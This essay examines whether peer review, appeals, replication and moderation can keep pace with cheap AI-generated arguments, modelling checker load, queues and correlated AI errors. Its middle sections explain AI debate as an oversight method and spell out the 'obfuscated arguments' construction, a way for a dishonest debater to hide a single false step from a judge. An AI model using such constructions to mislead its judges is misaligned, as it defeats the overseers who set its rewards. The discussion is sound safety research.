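# Can slow human error-correction keep up with fast, numerous and cheaply copied AI arguers?

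## How human error-correction works and what it assumes

Error-correction means finding out that an argument is wrong, before or after people accept it. Scientific journals do it through peer review, and courts do it through appeals. Researchers repeat one another's experiments, and sites such as Wikipedia rely on volunteers to undo bad contributions. These procedures all developed when a person had to write every argument. AI systems can now write plausible papers, legal filings, bug reports and answers faster and more cheaply than any person can, whether or not they are right. Below, an *AI arguer* is an AI system that produces arguments for others to accept, and a *checker* is a person or AI system that looks for errors in them.

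### Four ways to catch a bad argument

Peer review happens before publication. An editor reads the manuscript and may reject it without review (desk rejection). Otherwise, the editor asks researchers in the same field to look for errors and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that out of every 100 submissions, editors desk-reject 45, reject 25 after review and accept 30, though they admit these shares are speculative. Each round usually takes two or more reviewers, who spend about six hours per review. Journals rarely pay them. Reviewing took roughly 130 million hours in 2020. Universities bore most of that burden, and Aczel and his colleagues knew of none with an explicit policy on how much time its staff should give.

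Despite the time it takes, peer review catches only some errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The average reviewer found about three of the nine at best. In a 1998 test that *The Peer Review Process* describes, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. A rejected paper can also go to another journal. Aczel and colleagues estimate that the average paper goes to two journals before one accepts it, and the second journal's reviewers usually start from scratch.

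An appeal comes after the verdict, and the losing side has to start it. Shavell (1995) explained in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that this uses few resources because litigants know things about the court's mistakes and the higher court sits only in the cases where somebody objects. The losing side has a strong motive to point out an error, so the appeal judges don't have to search for it. The scheme works if people with no real grievance mostly stay away and if the higher court judges the disputed point better than the lower one did. When the higher court finds an error, it can reverse the decision or order a new hearing.

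Replication is much slower. A second team runs the study again, with new data or data the first team did not use, and checks whether it gets the same result. The largest recent effort in the social sciences, SCORE, began in 2019 (The New York Times, 2026) and involved 865 researchers (Karolinska Institutet, *Half of social science results cannot be replicated*, 2026). Its main replication results appeared in April 2026 as *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The team retested 164 papers from 2009 to 2018, and 49.3% held up. The oldest had been in print for ten years when the project began. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the new study may have its own faults. The journal may then print a correction, retract the paper or do nothing. Margalida and Colomer, in *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* (2016), looked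 at corrections from 1993 to 2014 and put the time to correction at 136 days for *Science* and 233 for *Nature*. Many of those corrections concerned figures or author details, so correcting a paper's central claim may well take longer.

In community moderation, readers do the checking. Anyone can undo a bad edit on Wikipedia. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users vote answers down and flag them for moderators, who can delete them. The work is unpaid and goes quickly when the fault is obvious. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before review, has moderators who screen papers without refereeing them. In October 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, attributes the change to a surge of AI-generated submissions. The change in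 effect left the checking of those papers to journals and conferences, which had their own queues.

### A plausible argument takes time to make

None of these procedures strictly limited how much people could send in, because most didn't need to. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that institutions in general relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to keep volume down. Their first example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that closed to submissions in 2023 because so many came from AI. They see the same problem in newspaper letters, comments to lawmakers, court filings and conference papers.

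Schneier and Sanders object to fraud, such as a lobbyist generating a stack of letters and passing them off as the views of separate people, but not to writing with AI in general. The rich have always been able to hire someone to polish their prose, and scientists whose first language isn't English often had to pay for that help. AI now offers it to everyone, including job seekers with clumsy CVs and citizens who want to tell a legislator about their own lives. Schneier and Sanders judge each use by whether it spreads power or concentrates it. This is awkward for anyone running a submissions process, because some of the extra volume comes from people who deserved a hearing all along and couldn't afford one.

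The essay offers only examples, but researchers have measured something similar on job sites. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that, before language models, workers who spent longer on an application tailored it more closely, so employers could treat tailoring as a sign of effort. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a freelancing site that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead.

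*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that the academic paper has lost its value as proof of work in the same way, since one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Checking has not become correspondingly easier. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) adds that an author works out the structure of an argument once, but every checker has to reconstruct it from the prose. Mathematics is a partial exception because an author can sometimes supply a proof that a computer verifies, but most fields have no equivalent.

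### Arguers are few and identifiable

An editor who knows the authors in a field can decide whom to check closely, and a moderator can ban a repeat offender. Both need to know who is arguing, and the number of arguers must stay manageable.

Kuhle models how checking changes as papers take less effort to write. Each author has a reputation, which is the probability that a paper of theirs is right. A reader can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unread. Suppose using a correct result gains the reader 1 point and using a wrong one loses 2. If the time a check takes is worth 0.3 points, readers do best to ignore authors with reputations below 0.3, trust those above 0.85 and check everyone in between. If more papers then compete for the same hours, and the time for a check becomes worth 0.6, readers check only authors between 0.6 and 0.7. At two-thirds, they check no one, and reputation alone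 decides whose work people use. If AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, readers check a wider range of authors instead.

This is only a model, but referees do judge papers partly by their authors' names. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it carried only a Nobel laureate's name, and 65% did when it carried only his junior co-author's.

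AI arguers make authors' names less informative just when checkers need them more. One person can run many accounts, and an established author may now sign text that a model wrote. Human and AI text are hard to tell apart. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that widely used detectors misclassified as AI-generated more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers, the people Schneier and Sanders hope will benefit. It also describes how overloaded institutions keep approving things at the usual rate with little or no examination. A steady rate of decisions is therefore weak evidence that a process still works.

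### Different arguers make different mistakes

Two reviewers are better than one mainly because they are unlikely to miss the same thing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

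If one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%, and their errors are independent, a false claim gets past both 0.5% of the time. If the first checker also misses every false claim the second one misses, the figure is 5%, ten times as high.

AI systems' errors overlap far more than people's do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so progress in AI alone won't obviously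 reduce the overlap.

Adding more models helps less than one would hope. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues tested the usual advice to pair models from different families. Doing so lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted changed little, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal states and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

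The same problem can affect a whole literature. Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and the rest are AI-written and repeat one system's answer. In Kuhle's model, when that answer is wrong, correct papers are still the majority as long as the AI-written share stays below 37.5%. Above that, anyone who follows the majority of papers repeats the AI's mistake.

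One advantage of shared errors is that a checker who has understood a mistake once can search for it everywhere else. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and checking whether models agree is a bad way to do that.

### The verdict can wait

Human institutions tolerate late corrections. Delay does harm, but a retraction that arrives after five years still reaches the person who made the error while they have a career to protect, and other researchers can stop building on the work.

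In AI training, by contrast, developers turn a verdict on the system's answer into a reward, the reward changes the system, and the developers then run many copies of the result. If someone finds the error months later, the system has already learned that the bad argument was rewarded. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) called alignment, the task of making an AI system's behaviour fit human values, "a training-time problem" because a system's behaviour and incentives are difficult to repair after training.

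They proposed allowing objections before the reward is set. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a *judge*, the person or model whose verdict decides the debate and sets the reward. Both systems see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Whatever one system gains, the other loses. Because human time is scarce here too, the researchers expected to train another model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates.

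Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, not compare everything about the two places. As in Shavell's reasoning about appeals, the party who knows where the error is points to it. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they offered as something to test. Their mathematical results, which let a weak judge settle enormous problems, assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

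### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people, using debaters who knew physics and judges who did not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the questions as mostly simple but counterintuitive. One was about the water level when icebergs with things frozen inside them melt. The dishonest debaters found several tricks, such as dodging questions or using a word in two senses, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. They could not block one trick, which Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false, with a few flawed steps that neither can find with reasonable effort.

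A small piece of logic shows how to build one. A debater has to defend F, which is false. The debater picks some related claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and offers two steps:

- Step 1: A is true.
- Step 2: if A is true, then F is true.

Together these steps would prove F, which is false, so one of them must be false too. If A is true, step 2 is false, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If A is false, step 1 is false and step 2 is true, since in formal logic an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Nobody in the room knows whether A is true, so nobody can say which step is false.

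When the opponent demands support for these steps, the debater does the same thing again with two new claims, B and C, each also about 50% likely:

- Step 1.1: if B is true, then A is true.
- Step 1.2: if step 1.1 holds, then A is true.
- Step 2.1: if C is true, then step 2 holds.
- Step 2.2: if step 2.1 holds, then step 2 holds.

Exactly one of the four is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater has.

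| A | The other claim that matters | The only false step |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so any one step is 75% likely to be sound. Each further level doubles the number of steps but still leaves only one false. After ten levels, each of the 1,024 steps is 99.9% likely to be sound, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. The honest debater does no better, because a debate follows a single path through the steps and the honest debater has to guess at every fork. The dishonest debater has to invent only ten claims, one for each level of the path.

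In ordinary language, the method is looser. The debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest person would say. After enough rounds, the debater has either a true claim to defend or enough false premises to support almost anything.

Simply distrusting long arguments would mean distrusting honest ones too, because they can look the same as dishonest ones. When Barnes and Christiano sketched honest arguments for their physics questions, some had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one debater say that a flaw is unlikely and the other say that there must be one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in a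 dishonest one. The debaters could write out their arguments in full for someone to check line by line, but this works only for arguments short enough to write out and read, and debate was meant to handle longer ones.

The logic is sound, as the table shows, but there is less evidence that the trick works in ordinary language. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and found them convincing. She thought she might sense that something was wrong in a dispute about mechanics, but would have no idea in one about quantum physics. Debate researchers have still taken the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats it as the main way the method could fail, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving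 and colleagues, 2025) presents a new set of rules designed to address it.

### Three difficulties that need different remedies

People who complain that AI is swamping the checkers may mean any of three things.

One problem is the quantity of weak arguments, such as legal filings that cite nonexistent cases or bug reports that describe functions the program doesn't have. A competent checker can reject one in minutes, but a thousand at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, roughly two weeks of one person's work. Anything that reduces their number or sorts them will help.

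Arguments that only experts can check are a harder problem than the same number of arguments that amateurs can check. Reviewing a thousand competent-looking papers, with two reviewers per paper and six hours per review, takes 12,000 hours of expert time. Recruiting amateurs doesn't help much. Limiting submissions helps, though it also turns away good work. An AI checker would also help if its errors differed from the AI arguer's.

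The number of arguments hardly matters when even one is too laborious for anyone to refute. At twenty levels, the construction above has more than a million steps, and reading them all at a minute each would take over 17,000 hours. Limiting each person to one submission a year wouldn't stop it. Expertise doesn't solve the problem either, since the honest debater is already an expert who knows the conclusion is false but still can't say which step is wrong.

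Someone running a review process can get a rough idea of which difficulty they have by testing a few items they believe are bad. They can time how long a competent checker takes to reject each one, then see whether a second checker, working alone, identifies the same flaw.

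## Estimating whether checkers can keep up

The time a competent check takes is one of three numbers that decide whether a process can cope. The others are how many items arrive and how many hours checkers can give. Together they make up the *load*:

load = (arrivals × hours per check) ÷ hours available

A hypothetical journal that receives 100 papers a month and gets two six-hour reviews of each needs 1,200 hours of reviewing a month. If its reviewers can give 1,500 hours, the load is 0.8. If submissions rise to 150 and nothing else changes, the journal needs 1,800 hours and the load is 1.2.

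### Counting the work and the hours

It is easier to count reviews than to estimate how long they take. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimated the total reviewing time for the 2027 edition of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They multiplied 40,458 papers by 3.09 reviews each and assumed three hours per review, which gives about 375,000 hours, or 188 years of full-time work. The total would double at the six hours per review that Aczel and colleagues used for journals, so it is worth timing some real reviews before relying on the estimate.

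Resubmitted papers also add to reviewers' workload. In a simulated research community in *Science Utopia?* (2026), letting authors resubmit rejected papers raised the number of reviews per active reviewer from about two to 6.64 by the tenth year. Adding researchers had no such effect, because they reviewed papers as well as writing them. AI arguers add papers without adding reviewers, so they affect workload more like resubmissions than like new researchers. If a journal rejects 60% of the papers it receives and half of those return once, its total submissions are 30% higher than its new papers alone, or about 43% higher if papers keep returning at that rate.

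The hours available for checking are harder to estimate, because most checkers are volunteers. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites data from one large submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of accepted invitations may hardly have changed, because the number sent more than doubled. In Achim's model, though, reviewers volunteer more time when they expect the work to establish something valuable. When papers take less effort to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, the average paper under review gets worse, and reviewers withdraw. Past some point the supply of hours stops growing and may shrink, even if the editor assigns reviewers as well as possible. Nobody has tested this prediction, but it is a good reason to count the hours that checkers gave last year rather than the names on the reviewer list.

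### Waiting times rise before the hours run out

A load of 0.95 seems to leave 5% to spare. But papers arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms even when there are enough hours on average. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model a journal's reviewers as a single desk that handles one paper at a time. If the desk can finish μ papers a day and M arrive, the average paper spends

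T = 1 ÷ (μ − M)

days in review. For a desk that can finish one paper a day, this gives:

| Load | Average days in review |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising the load from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a day to the wait, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds three months. An institution can therefore absorb growth for years and then get into serious trouble within a year. The figures assume a single desk. A journal with many reviewers working in parallel can get closer to 1 before waits become long, and a burst of papers at a deadline makes them long sooner. Bichler and Gopal rely only on the general pattern, that waits grow much faster as the load approaches 1.

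The formula no longer applies when the load is above 1, because the queue keeps growing. The invented journal with a load of 1.2 receives 150 papers a month and can review 125. After a year it has a backlog of 300 papers, which would take almost two and a half months to clear if no new ones came in.

The alternative is to spend less time on each paper. As Bichler and Gopal put it, a journal with a fixed number of reviewing hours can examine papers more closely only by making authors wait longer or by reviewing fewer papers. Conferences have to announce decisions on a fixed date, so they can't build a backlog. For ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues counted 3.09 reviews per paper by early November, down from roughly four in earlier years. Reviewers also had four rating levels instead of six. In simulations fitted to the ratings, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell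 by 5.4 percentage points in a year. Having fewer reviews per paper and fewer rating levels accounted for 4.7 of those points.

Some institutions simply leave part of the work unchecked. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for how much gets checked when the load is above 1. Written in terms of load, it is

share checked = m + (1 − m) ÷ load

where m is the share of checking that a machine can do at any volume. If m is 0.2 and the load on people is 2, checkers cover 60% of the work. If the volume doubles, they cover 40%. If a machine can do all the checking, volume doesn't matter. Most institutions are nowhere near that, and Gan puts ICLR's m close to zero because its reviewers read papers and don't rerun the code.

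### Bad checking attracts more to check

The estimate so far treats the number of arrivals as fixed, but it depends partly on how well a journal checks. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, point out that authors do much of the sorting themselves by not sending weak papers to good journals. When submissions rise, editors have to overwork their best reviewers or invite worse ones. Verdicts then become more random, and authors who see that their weak papers have a chance submit them too.

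Bergstrom and Gross think it unlikely that every author would end up submitting everything. Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, extended Bergstrom and Gross's model so that the randomness of reviews is constant while the load is below 1 and grows in proportion to the excess above it. As submitting gets easier in this model, the number of submissions rises gently and then jumps until nearly every author submits. Doubling the reviewers' capacity doesn't reverse the jump, but roughly halving the baseline randomness of reviews can.

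The feedback in Liu and Tan's model is believable, but the sharp tipping point is less so, because they chose the model's settings for illustration and the tipping point moves when the settings change. They also use one number for how many papers reviewers can handle and how many the journal publishes. Adding reviewers in their model therefore also means accepting more papers, which may be part of why it helps so little. Still, an institution that already rushes its checks should expect more arrivals next year than the current trend suggests.

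### What gets past hurried checkers

Load describes the strain on checkers, but readers care about how much of the material that passes is wrong. The following figures are invented and based on the assumption that every sound paper passes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flawed papers | 3,000 (30%) | 10,000 (50%) |
| Share of flawed papers that checkers catch | 60% | 40% |
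| Flawed papers that pass | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Sound papers that pass | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Flawed share of what passes | about 15% | 37.5% |

Submissions doubled, but the number of flawed papers that passed rose fivefold. The share of papers with flaws also grew by two-thirds, and the share of flawed papers that checkers missed grew by half, which together give 2 × 5/3 × 3/2 = 5.

By contrast, the share of published papers that are flawed would have stayed at 15% if only the number of papers had doubled. The worse mix of papers alone would have raised it to 29%, and the hurried checking alone to 20%. So limiting submissions makes the published record more reliable only if it gives checkers more time or keeps out a larger proportion of flawed papers than of sound ones.

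A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. Reviewers in the planted-error experiments found at most about a third of the errors, although a paper with several errors can be rejected for any one of them.

Many venues have too little space to accept every sound paper. Suppose the venue in the example still has only the 8,200 places it filled before and draws at random from the 16,000 papers that now pass. It would publish about 5,125 sound papers, down from 7,000, even though authors submitted more sound papers than before. Real venues do better than a random draw, but the harm to good papers is similar. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that if ICLR decided on first-round scores alone, it would reject 13% of the papers in the top tenth in 2023 and 25% in 2027. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models a moderate rise in the randomness of reviews, which lowers the quality of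 accepted papers by 14%, mostly through swaps among borderline papers.

### One argument that is too long to check

Load assumes that a check has some known length. This is no help with a single argument so long that nobody can read all of it. Suppose an argument has n steps, of which k are flawed, and a checker examines s steps at random and recognises any flaw on sight. The chance of finding at least one flaw is about

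1 − (1 − k/n)^s

because each step examined is sound with probability 1 − k/n, and the checker fails only if all s of them are sound. (The true chance is slightly higher, since nobody would examine the same step twice.) For an argument of 1,000 steps:

| Steps examined | Chance of finding a flaw if 1 step is flawed | If 20 steps are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% |

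If a checker does four times the work, finding a flaw goes from likely to nearly certain when the argument has twenty flaws, but the chance stays below one in five when it has only one. The checker would have to read 950 of the 1,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding that single flaw. An institution could hire enough people to bring its load down to 0.5 and still accept the argument with one flaw.

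Unlike the checkers in the formula, real checkers sometimes miss flaws in the steps they check. If a checker recognises only one flawed step in three, the 64% falls to 28%. But experts go straight to the steps that look suspicious instead of picking steps at random, which is why most bad arguments are easier to refute than the table implies. Obfuscated arguments remove this advantage because no step looks worse than the others.

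Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument that survives such checks only if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. A conclusion that rests on several separate lines of evidence is robust in this sense, since one bad step undermines only one of them. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

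Sometimes a checker can refute the conclusion without finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that isn't prime. A dishonest debater argues that it has no smaller prime factors by splitting the possible factors into two ranges and claiming that neither contains one. One of the claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number. The honest debater can instead run a standard test for primes and prove that the test works. The dishonest debater will answer that the proof must have a mistake somewhere. The judge can see that the proof is much simpler than the factoring problem, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to defeat debate. They worry about questions on which both sides' arguments look equally complicated.

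### Copied arguments and copied checkers

An AI system can write a hundred versions of an argument about as easily as one. The amount of work this creates for human checkers depends on what the versions have in common.

If a hundred papers share a flaw, one refutation can answer them all. Suppose it takes 12 hours to find the flaw in the first paper and 15 minutes to confirm that another paper has it. Checkers can then deal with all hundred in about 37 hours, instead of the 1,200 that separate reviews would take. But they have to know that the papers belong together and see one another's work. If ten journals receive ten papers each and keep their findings private, the total is over 140 hours. Rejecting papers as a group is also risky, because if the refutation is mistaken, checkers will wrongly reject every sound paper in the group.

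Rewording makes redundant papers harder to spot. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, describe a demonstration in which researchers produced three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each, none similar enough to trigger a warning from similarity software. The same researchers found 411 effectively redundant papers among 3,465 studies based on a US health survey. Such papers escape detection mostly because the checks match wording. A simple register of each paper's research question and data would group the reworded papers together.

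Versions with different flaws take more work, because each needs a fresh check. An arguer who learns why one version failed can change the faulty step and try again within the hour. The checker then has to read the new step and everything that depends on it.

Institutions can copy AI checkers too, running as many as they can pay for, which adds many hours to the denominator of the load fraction. These hours lower load as much as the same number of hours from different people, but they are worth less. Suppose an AI checker misses 40% of flawed papers. If its misses are random slips, three independent runs would miss only about 6%. If instead three-quarters of the misses come from a kind of flaw that it never recognises, it would still miss about 30% after three runs or three thousand.

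Human reviewers may also be becoming more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that the overlap between the criticisms in different reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviewers may be using the same AI tools, or they may have become better at finding the same real flaws. Better detection should also make their scores agree more, but Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two readings of one paper fell from 0.20 to 0.19 over that year, which is slight evidence against the second explanation. Whatever the cause, when reviews make the same points, each additional one gives an editor less new information.

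### When refuting costs more than producing

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. One can test this adage, now called Brandolini's law, by dividing the hours spent refuting an argument by the hours spent writing it.

Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more effort than producing it, used to be badly wrong for ordinary papers. Authors spent months writing a paper, and two reviewers spent about 12 hours between them checking it. The reworded manuscripts took two hours each to write, so the same 12 hours of review is six times the writing time, which is close to Brandolini's ratio. If software writes papers unattended, its owner's time per paper approaches zero and the ratio has no upper limit.

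The law also fails whenever a check is mechanical. Checking whether a court case exists takes minutes, and a program can reject an invalid formal proof without anyone reading it. The law fails for large families of copies too, because the effort of one refutation is spread over all of them.

Checkers don't always have to refute a claim. An editor can reject a paper because its authors haven't made their case, without deciding whether its claim is true. This moves the work back to the arguer, which is why desk rejection takes so much less effort than review. Editors also reject some sound papers this way. But someone answering a false claim that the public already believes has to refute it in full.

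Speed matters as well as cost. In what debaters call a "Gish gallop", a speaker makes weak points faster than an opponent can answer them. The opponent's load stays above 1 until time runs out, even if each point is easy to refute.

The law probably holds for obfuscated arguments, because Barnes and Christiano saw no easier way to find the flaw in theirs than to check every step.

### What to measure and what failure looks like

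Someone who runs a checking process can collect most of the necessary numbers within a few months:

- **Arrivals**, with returning items and reworded copies counted separately.
- **Hours per check**, from a sample of checkers who log their time.
- **Hours given** by checkers in the last period.
- **Catch rate**, from items with known flaws that the organisers slip in among the others.
- **Flawed share of what passes**, from a slow and thorough recheck of a random sample.

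The last two also give an estimate of how many flawed items arrive. If the recheck suggests that 1,200 flawed papers passed and the catch rate is 60%, about 3,000 arrived.

It also helps to send some items to two panels that don't communicate with each other. Agreement within a panel is a poor substitute, because discussion brings its members' scores together whether or not it makes them more accurate. In 2021 NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, gave 882 papers to two committees. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion barely increased agreement between the committees.

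Growing delay is the first sign of trouble at institutions that let a queue form. Comparing it with the growth in submissions helps estimate the load, which is the arrival rate divided by the checkers' capacity. If submissions rise by 5% and waiting times by 50%, the load is probably close to 1. Where decisions come out on a fixed date, delay won't reveal overload, so evaluators have to examine the reviews themselves.

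Although a drop in review length is easy to detect, it is hard to interpret. Gan found that the average ICLR review fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, while the number of reviews per paper stayed near four. Reviewers' stated confidence also fell. But reviews averaged only 404 words in 2019, and a reviewer with a chatbot can now produce a review of any length in seconds, so logged hours are a better measure of reviewers' effort.

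The most serious sign is that verdicts have become worse at predicting a paper's later worth. Gan compared review scores with how often the papers were later cited. For papers based on proofs, the rank correlation fell from 0.55 in the 2019–2023 conferences to 0.38 in 2024–2025, and for papers based on benchmarks, from 0.56 to 0.37. Some of this drop may appear only because the newer papers have had little time to collect citations. Comparing each year's papers at the same age, say two years after the decision, would remove this problem, but the institution would not learn of a failure until two years after it began.

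## Measuring the load on peer review

The number of papers submitted is the best-known part of the load on peer review. It is harder to find out whether reviewers are keeping up, whether the papers have become worse, and how much of the growth in submissions AI caused.

### How many papers arrive

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's own counts of September submissions as 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. Submissions roughly doubled in the first eight years, growing about 10% a year, and roughly doubled again in the next two, growing about 40% a year. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, well over a third fewer than it did.

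Most of the acceleration is recent. The annual submission totals that Achim cites rose 14% from 2024 to 2025, to 284,486, but September 2026 was 70% above an average month of 2025. October was higher still, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). So the steepest growth began about three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and after arXiv had started turning away unreviewed survey and position papers in computer science.

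The September papers brought almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators, or about two for every nine papers. Boboris gives no earlier ticket count, so it isn't clear whether a typical paper causes more work than it used to.

Submissions to the big publishers are growing too. Achim reports that Elsevier received about 3.5 million in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, while Springer Nature's rose by over 30% to 3.1 million. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by 4–6% a year through much of the twentieth century. Suppose Elsevier's editors desk-rejected 45% of the extra 700,000 submissions and sent the rest to two reviewers for six hours each, in line with the estimates of Aczel and colleagues. Reviewing the increase alone would then have taken about 4.6 million hours. But these totals count submissions rather than papers, so a paper submitted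 to three Elsevier journals counts three times.

ICLR has grown faster and less evenly. These are the counts that Arbuzov and colleagues give, with the growth they imply:

| Conference | Papers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 972 | |
| 2019 | 1,565 | 61% |
| 2020 | 2,560 | 64% |
| 2023 | 4,833 | 24% a year since 2020 |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 44% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 65% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 115% |

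Authors submit to ICLR in the autumn of the year before the conference, so the 2023 papers predate ChatGPT. After ChatGPT came out, ICLR grew roughly twice as fast as it had from 2020 to 2023, but no faster than it had from 2018 to 2020, at least until the 2027 edition.

The measured load also depends on which papers one counts. For ICLR 2026, Bichler and Gopal count 19,814 submissions, including withdrawn and desk-rejected ones. The organisers' report, ICLR (2026), counts 19,525 valid submissions, of which 13,763 reached a decision. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, or 27% of the valid submissions and 39% of the decided ones. If an institution switches between these counts from one year to the next, part of the apparent change in load will come from the switch.

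### Who absorbs the extra papers

Desk rejection spares reviewers some of the extra papers. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, desk rejections rose by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions rose by 43%. Editors desk-rejected 1.69 papers for every one they accepted in 2022, and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances grew by only about 17%. Much of the extra work therefore fell on editors, who are fewer than reviewers and can't decline to read a submission.

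Conferences can recruit their own authors as reviewers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Its programme committee tripled, to 28,000 people. The organisers removed papers that broke the rules and got at least two human reviews for each of the remaining 22,977. That is a minimum of about 46,000 reviews, or 1.6 per committee member.

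AAAI's number of submissions per reviewer therefore fell in the year that its submissions doubled. This is the best evidence that peer review can grow quickly. But a committee that triples in a year has at least two newcomers for every returning member, and the headcount doesn't measure how well they review.

The reviewing load at ICLR grew between the 2026 and 2027 conferences. For 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, just over four each. The 2027 conference had received 125,048 reviews by early November, so the same number of reviewers would have had to write nearly seven each. The total would have been higher if ICLR had not reduced the number of reviews per paper.

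Some of this work goes into papers that the authors then withdraw. Arbuzov and colleagues found that authors withdrew 20.9% of reviewed ICLR papers in 2023 and 25.2% in 2025, mostly papers with low scores. At four reviews of three hours each, the papers withdrawn in 2025 took about 35,000 hours of reviewing, though the authors may have learned something from the reviews.

### Whether the papers have become worse

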